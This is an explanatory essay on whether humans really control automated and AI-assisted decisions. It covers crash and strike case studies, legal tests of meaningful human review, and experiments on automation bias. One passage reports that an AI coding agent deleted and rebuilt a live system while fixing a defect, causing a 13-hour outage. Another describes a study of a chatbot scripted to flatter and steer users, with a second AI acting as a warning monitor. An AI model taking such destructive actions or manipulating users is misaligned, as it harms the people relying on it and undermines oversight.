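After a plane crash or a strike on a school, investigators and journalists work out who saw what and when, sometimes minute by minute, and somebody usually takes the blame. Case reports are therefore the best evidence on whether the people blamed were in control, a question that trials and usage logs rarely help answer.

### The operator as crumple zone

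*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the person blamed had little control over the system involved. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, workers clearing a clogged pipe in March 1979 accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. No instrument directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that the reactor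 had too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made errors, but managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had cut corners on valve tests, and the designers had given the operators a misleading gauge.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot needs airspeed readings, so it handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At extreme angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the sea four minutes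 and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed by that standard.

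The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused six known accidents with massive overdoses. The machine's display showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing, and that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident.

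### A test drive in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber's software misclassified Herzberg, and Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking system, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Vasquez was looking down for most of that time. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone and that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Her lawyers said the show was only playing in the background while she checked a work device. The board named her distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency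 that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. Some months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The reactor, the plane and the car all had automated controls, which act unless somebody stops them. A person has to act on advice before it has any effect, so someone who signs a bad recommendation looks more responsible than Vasquez does. But advisory systems divide the work the same way. The machine handles the routine cases well, the person has to catch the rare failure with little practice at spotting one, and the rules name that person as the one in charge. The stall warning on Flight 447 is a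 closer parallel because it was a kind of advice, and it stopped when the danger was greatest.

When a system only advises or selects, the same four questions help distinguish blame from control: what the system recommended, what the person could have known, how long the person had to decide, and who had to answer for the result.

### A risk score for Dutch parents

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The model only recommended whom to check, and the officials decided whether there was fraud.

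According to Amnesty, the officials could see that a family had a high score but weren't told why. They could ask the parents for contracts and receipts, but they couldn't tell whether the score came from a suspicious claim or from a foreign passport, so they had no basis for discounting it. An official could wait for documents to arrive, so time was not the main constraint.

Choosing whom to check can make one group look worse than another even if every check is fair. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each include 100 with a minor mistake in their paperwork. If the model selects 300 families from the first group and 50 from the second for officials to check, they will find about 30 mistakes in the first and five in the second. The first group will appear to have six times as many mistakes, even though officials judged every file correctly. If the model is then trained on these results,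 it will select even more families from the first group.

Mistakes led to ruinous debts because of the law, or the way officials and judges read it. Until late 2019, a family that had failed to pay or document a small part of its childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. Investigators also targeted all the clients of certain childcare agencies without relying on the model, so it is unclear how many of the tens of thousands of affected families the model selected.

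The parents took the blame first, as supposed fraudsters. They fit Elish's description even less well than an operator does, because they had no control over the system. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, judges and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, but he won the election in March and stayed on as prime minister. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, so no individual official became a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

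### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that the army began to rely on its lists after a manual check of a few hundred names found it about 90 per cent accurate.

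One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The underlying intelligence existed, but the sources said nobody required them to examine it.

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people would be misidentified. Checking that the target is male catches the mistake only when the person is a woman, so it misses a man who shares a militant's nickname or has inherited his phone. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve the entire list in a little over five 40-hour weeks.

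The army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. By this account, Lavender did not recommend anyone as a target. In both accounts, a person approved each target, but they differ on what that person did before approving it. The 20-second figure comes from interviews, and the army has not released records that could confirm or refute it. Abraham's report does not identify anyone whom the army held responsible for a wrongly marked name.

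### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156. Signs of a school had been visible from above for a decade. A *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017.

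The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the cause. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. The head of US Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

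Most of what is known about the American decisions comes from anonymous sources. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that an official had told NPR that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* describes a *New York Times* report that investigators would probably blame old targeting data. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

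The unnamed sources disagree about how much the software contributed. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. O'Connor cites press reports in which officials mention over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

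Some of those warnings may have come from the software. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder reports that another warning, an analyst's note about the site, did not reach the people who needed it because the military's databases were not connected.

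If CNN's sources are right, staff accepted an old target and dismissed an alert to check it. Both actions saved work, although accepting the target looks like deference to the system and dismissing the alert looks like defiance. Police also save work when they leave a risk score unchanged, as do doctors when they click past a drug alert.

#### What the companies say

The main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike, all in one program. Albergotti says that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise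 documents for Maven. None of this establishes that Maven recommended the school as a target.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, had earlier credited the technology and the troops with making 2,000 strikes in 48 hours possible, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. Both statements could be true, but a company that takes credit for the pace of the strikes also bears some responsibility for how that pace affected checking.

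Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, and said that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting the blame to an unnamed "human". His answer concerns formal authority, but who had real authority depends on what the human saw and how long they had to review it.

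#### What reviewers could have known, and when

Albergotti writes that an internet search would have revealed the school, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for image-analysis software to make that comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone asked. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts gave the reviewers a reason to check.

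Reviewers normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. That is much longer than 20 seconds, but the American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 50 people each spent 16 hours reviewing 1,000 targets, they would have 48 minutes for each one. Ten people would have less than ten minutes. Nobody has published the number of reviewers. According to press accounts summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the preceding weeks, which would have strained any review team.

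By late November, nobody had publicly taken responsibility. President Trump at first tried to blame Iran. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer carried an Associated Press reconstruction in which an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In September, the German news site heise online (2026) reported that the UN blamed outdated target data and considered the strike a war crime. So far, nobody has become a crumple zone by absorbing the blame for the system, but that could happen if the findings name a junior analyst and leave out whoever set the pace.

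### Failures that never happened

Medsker and Virmani (2026) object in *The accountability vacuum* that Elish's idea covers only part of what such workers do. The workers blamed after a failure also make the routine corrections that prevent most failures, but the system gets the credit for being reliable.

In September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but the public did not hear of it until the 1990s. Most corrections are far less dramatic and are never reported. If a tool makes 100 serious errors and its reviewers catch 95, journalists can write about the other five, and a reader of those five reports will conclude that the reviewers approve whatever the tool produces. Corrections by child-protection workers in Allegheny County are an exception only because a technical fault let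 researchers see which wrong scores the workers had resisted.

A reviewer who catches 95 errors in 100 has real authority, so a handful of disasters is weak evidence that software is in control. This objection has little force against the Lavender case if the officers' account is accurate, because checking a target's sex could have prevented few mistakes.

### "The computer said so"

Blame can also shift from people to software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812.

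In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect and deleted and rebuilt a live system, which put a service out of action for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Kiro acted rather than advised, so the case is closer to the Uber crash than to a bail score. But Air Canada had tried to blame its chatbot, and the contrast suggests that organisations blame whichever party is cheaper to blame. The airline would have had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, whereas Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and could lose sales by blaming it.

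Medsker and Virmani argue that a compulsory human review often serves as a liability shield, giving an organisation both a legal defence and somebody to blame. The law may or may not accept such a review as a real decision. A system's advice can also shield an official, as it may have shielded the Kentucky judges who could point to a recommendation of leniency. Signing off on a decision can therefore expose a junior reviewer to blame but protect a senior one, depending on who gives their account first.

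### When the blame is deserved

Elish accepts that people have to answer for what machines do, because machines can't. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error rather than the designer's or the manager's.

One test of whether blame is fair is whether a competent, attentive person with the same information could have prevented the harm. Such a person could not have prevented the Therac-25 overdoses, because the machine's display indicated that it had given no dose. In Tempe, such a person could probably have braked in time, so Vasquez deserves some of the blame. Most people probably can't stay attentive for hours while a car drives itself. That is a good reason to blame Uber too, since it designed the job, but it doesn't excuse Vasquez, who had a show playing.

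One party's responsibility for a death does not reduce another's. If Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, and Uber could have prevented it by leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on, both are responsible for it. Convicting only Vasquez was therefore consistent with the facts about her, but it gave a misleading picture of who had control.

When the test is applied to advice, responsibility often falls on people higher in the hierarchy. A Dutch official who couldn't see the reasons for a score had less chance to prevent the harm than the managers who withheld those reasons. If officers in Gaza had 20 seconds, whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough made a more important choice than the officers did. The people in charge chose to rely on the system, and they knew or could have found out how often it was wrong. Blaming them doesn't require deciding whether the software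 had power of its own.

### One school among thousands of targets

Case reports cannot show how common such failures are, because the school in Minab would be equally well documented whether it was the only mistake or one of many. By O'Connor's count, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran within a month. If analysts misidentified 1 per cent of them, that would be 130 mistakes, and most might be empty warehouses or private houses that no foreign journalist visited. If the school was the only mistake, the rate would be less than one in 10,000.

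Public reports also over-represent failures that kill many people at once, lead to a lawsuit or are exposed by an insider, because those are the ones that get investigated. A tool that slightly worsens thousands of decisions may never produce a case. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took years to emerge because each family knew only about its own debt.

A single case also can't show what would have happened without the system. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by the overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies the way the military already works. He thinks checking the results afterwards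 matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

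## Legal tests of whether a human really decided

To judge whether a human really decided, courts and regulators need a rule they can apply to millions of loans, job applications and insurance claims. They can't spend years on each case, as an inquiry into who was in control in a single crash can. Some look at how heavily people rely on a system's output. Others look at what the human reviewer did, or at whether there were other reasons for the decision.

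These rules can give different answers in the same case. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan, and 300 of them have a credit score below the bank's cut-off. A loan officer makes the final decision on every application and refuses 294 of the 300.

### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, Europe's privacy regulators wrote in 2017 that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human gives it only a token review.

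In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, and found that the human review was little more than symbolic. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over other deactivations, which it found were fully automated. Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

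The bank in the example has a human reviewer, so a genuine review would seem to take its refusals outside Article 22. But the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that producing a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A woman had asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, but the court rejected this defence. Software calculates the score without human help, so the decision is solely automated, however carefully the loan officer works.

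The court wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The ruling also means that an agency may not produce such a score unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that Germany's scoring law met the requirements.

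The evidence that lenders relied on SCHUFA scores was the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". This is in effect an agreement rate, which doesn't show how many decisions the score changed. If the bank in the example would have refused 280 of the 300 applicants on income and debts alone, the score changed about 14 decisions. If it would have refused only 50, the score changed 244. The refusal rate is 98 per cent in both cases, but the score plausibly plays what the CJEU called a "determining role" only in the second. Hoffmann (2023) points out in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring"* that the ruling leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

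German courts have since disagreed about what credit agencies owe people. In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg found that the credit score was clearly decisive, which it inferred from banks' letters and the fact that firms pay for the score, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In April, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, dismissed a similar claim and held that an agency need not explain its scoring logic where there is no automated decision. Later that month, LG Bayreuth (2025) ordered an agency to disclose which data it had used in a score and how they were weighted. In November, an administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had to explain one consumer's score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

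The Austrian dispute was about an algorithm that estimates job seekers' prospects. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the data protection authority conceded that internal guidelines gave employment advisers the final say, but argued that the guidelines were not binding and that nobody could check whether advisers followed them. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a federal court nevertheless found the system lawful in September 2025 and confirmed that advisers kept full decision-making authority. Polish job-centre counsellors had similar authority on paper but hardly ever used it.

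### A duty to know about automation bias

The EU's AI Act sets rules for how companies build and use a system rather than a test of who made the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

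Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, so these duties will apply to an AI system that scores the bank's applicants. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start in August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

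Knowing about automation bias may not protect people much against it. Doctors in Pakistan made worse diagnoses when GPT-4o's advice contained errors, even though they had taken a course on evaluating AI output. A loan officer could know about automation bias and still refuse 294 of the 300 applicants without noticing a wrong score.

### What the reviewer did

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Solely automated decisions are now generally lawful, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and allow them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

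The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains its test in *Meaningful human involvement*. A reviewer must have the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome, and must consider whether the outcome is appropriate instead of simply applying it. This is close to a test of who has real authority.

When the ICO looked at recruitment software, most employers told it that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that employers were often making solely automated decisions. In the ICO's illustration, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager has made a real decision about the green candidates but rubber-stamped the rejection of the red ones. The loan officer could do the same by studying applicants just below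 the cut-off and signing the other refusals unread.

Organisations' own accounts of their reviews are more favourable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. Organisations have a reason to overstate how thorough their reviews are, since a meaningful review frees them from the duties that come with automated decisions.

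The test isn't settled yet. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026 and still called the guidance "forthcoming" that November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO also has to write a statutory code of practice, which courts must take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). Ministers can make regulations that define particular kinds of review as meaningful or not.

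For the intelligence services, the same Act sets a much weaker test. A decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. This tests only formal authority, so a process passes even if an analyst has 20 seconds per file and approves whatever the system recommends.

When a human meaningfully reviews a decision, the safeguards for automated decisions also stop applying, even if the software heavily influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule of public law could fill this gap. In the 1970s, a minister ordered the council in Tameside to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time without the teachers' help, but hadn't found out whether it could. The courts held that a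 decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right question. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore find out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

This would make it harder for officials to excuse themselves by saying they trusted the tool. But judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and the rule binds public authorities, not private banks.

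Several American states also specify what a human reviewer must do in health insurance decisions. Since January 2025, California has barred software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement.

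Cigna's doctors probably could not meet either standard in 1.2 seconds per claim. Cigna has said that the system behind those denials is neither AI nor an algorithm, but California's law also covers any "other software tool". An insurer might have more success arguing that it refused a claim because of a wrong code, not because the care was medically unnecessary. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their staff's care themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

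### Other reasons for the same decision

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court asked whether a judge had reasons for a sentence besides the risk scores from a program called COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the trial judge mentioned his high scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

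The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and any report containing the score must include written warnings about the score's limits.

The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, but the judge could not have known this. A judge who has seen a high score may find the other reasons for prison more convincing, much as access to a chatbot made Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers more confident. A judge can also easily list other reasons afterwards, since most criminal files contain several.

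In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to adopt extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, staff training and a way for affected people to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the campaigning legal group Democracy Forward, criticises the Department of Homeland Security for avoiding this label by pointing to the people who review its systems' output.

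One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower on the border that detects people and alerts agents. The department says the system "merely alerts" them. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. The Dutch benefits model had a similar role, since it selected the families that officials checked.

Froude also argues that nobody can review an AI system's output without being influenced by it. That may be true, but the amount of influence matters. In Dane County, seeing the bail score raised commissioners' agreement with it by only about 6 percentage points. Her stronger argument is that the memorandum's phrase "*a* principal basis" allows an agent's own judgement to be one basis for a decision and the system's output another.

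### The same bank under each rule

The table compares a loan officer who signs low-score refusals after only a glance with one who studies every file. Each refuses 294 of the 300 applicants. *Loomis* applies only to sentencing, and the White House memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so their rows show what would happen if the same tests applied to the bank.

| Rule | Officer glances and signs | Officer studies every file |
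|---|---|---|
| EU, SCHUFA ruling | Producing the score is probably a decision, and the credit agency must explain it | Probably the same, unless the agency can show that the score wasn't decisive |
| EU, Article 14 of the AI Act (from December 2027) | Design duties apply | Design duties apply |
| UK, 2025 Act | Refusals are solely automated, so the bank must provide the safeguards | The safeguards don't apply |
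| *State v. Loomis* | Unlawful unless other reasons support the refusal | Probably lawful |
| White House memorandum | Probably high-impact | Open to argument |

The British test comes closer than the SCHUFA ruling to identifying who controls the decision, but it is harder to apply. A court would need to know what the officer did with each file. Records of how long she had it open might help, but they can't show what she was thinking. The European court needs to know only how the score affects lending, and that effect matters to the applicant however diligent the officer was.

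American credit law largely doesn't depend on whether a human really decided. A lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons, at least on request, and must disclose any credit score it relied on, even if software made the decision. The applicant can therefore spot some mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, without first proving that the loan officer merely approved the software's recommendation.

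### Whether oversight rules protect people or tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override a tool, they often make its results worse. The promise of oversight also helps governments justify tools that would otherwise be hard to defend. Front-line staff then risk becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the tools' failures.

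In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had enough doubts about COMPAS to require written warnings, but it let courts keep using the tool, partly because a human judge would make the final decision.

Green would require an agency that wants to adopt a tool to first justify using any algorithm for the given decision, and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

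Judges often depart from risk scores, and Allegheny County's child-protection workers resisted some wrong ones. Defenders of human review can cite both as evidence that professionals do better than Green suggests. But most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made results worse by overriding the algorithm, so frequent overrides don't answer Green's objection.

Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of having a human involved. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list others, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity and slowing the process down. They agree that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what that person can do, but they propose specifying the role and designing the whole system around it. A loan officer who meets an applicant can learn that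 the missed payments date from a stay in hospital, which the score would not show. For the same reason, human review can be valuable on appeal, when the applicant supplies new facts, even if routine review of every file achieves little.

The effect of oversight rules depends on what organisations would do if the law stopped accepting a human signature as a safeguard. If they would abandon a flawed tool, the rules have helped to keep it in use, but even a mediocre reviewer may prevent some harm if they would otherwise let the tool decide alone. Britain's Act allows organisations to let the tool decide, since a bank that gives up on meaningful review can automate its refusals and provide the safeguards instead.

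Green's demand for evidence doesn't depend on the answer to that question. The SCHUFA ruling, the British Act and *Loomis* don't require an organisation to show that its reviewers would notice a mistake. Testing reviewers on practice files that include a few wrong scores would be more useful to a court than the officer's 98 per cent refusal rate.

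## Tests of ways to keep human judgement independent

A bank can plant mistakes in files to test whether a loan officer notices wrong scores, but if she misses them, the bank still has to decide what to change. Researchers have tried making people think before they see the advice, explaining the advice, adapting it to each user, and having a second AI system warn about the first. An organisation may want staff to accept wrong advice less often, make better decisions overall, or still be able to do the job when the system fails. Researchers often treat these as one goal in trials, but a change that helps with one can do nothing for the others or make them worse.

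### Thinking before accepting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. The workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some workers immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others got a "cognitive forcing function", a design feature meant to make them think before accepting the suggestion. They had to choose for themselves before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

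| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated from the rows below) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter and roughly halved the number of correct answers lost to it. But they did not improve results overall. People seem to have lost about as much on the questions where the AI was right as they gained on the others, though a 5-point gap could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first was not measurably better than a 30-second wait. However, deciding first also gives an employer a record of what each person would have done unaided.

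Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Their evidence is mainly correlational, in that people who liked or trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex but did not trust or like them significantly less. Staff who find a design tiresome may still learn to click through it.

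Later tests of such prompts have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. People who first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. When a further analysis adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group ranked last for accuracy instead of first, so even the better prompt may not have helped. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forcing functions worsened automation bias.

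### A second system that gives warnings

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulation on 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot's script included manipulative moves, such as flattery and favouring one brand. For some participants, a second AI system read each message and displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. People accepted 71.7 per cent of the choices the chatbot steered them towards when there were no warnings, and 53.7 per cent when there were. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, acceptance was not significantly lower than with no warning.

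The choices had no real consequences, and each group had only 30 people. Every choice also followed a manipulative message, so the trial can't show whether warnings would make people reject good advice too. People who got warnings were no more likely to report noticing manipulation, so the warnings changed their choices without making them better at spotting manipulation themselves. Whoever controls a monitor that issues such warnings could use it to steer people, and *AI Watchdog* recommends independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot for this reason.

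A human colleague may be less likely than another model to overlook the same things as the adviser, but could defer to advice they have already seen. An office could avoid this by asking for the colleague's opinion before showing them the recommendation, though two people would then have to work on the same case.

### Explanations

Explanations should help people reject bad advice, because a person who sees a poor reason can disregard the recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each had a chance to correct the other.

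On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people got 88. Across the tasks, explanations often made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily see its mistakes.

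Bansal and colleagues also tried arguing for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl (2024) tested whether explanations help people tell which AI recommendations to override. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher or a professor. They all got the same recommendations, but some saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and others saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "she". According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode 4.5 percentage points more recommendations when the highlights concerned gender, because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate.

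The suspicion was reasonable, but knowing that a system relies on gender doesn't show whether a particular woman is a professor. The result also means that whoever controls the explanations can raise or lower the override rate without changing the recommendations.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice when a model used a characteristic such as gender directly, but not when it used something correlated with gender. Explanations also made people agree more with biased models, although telling people about the bias helped.

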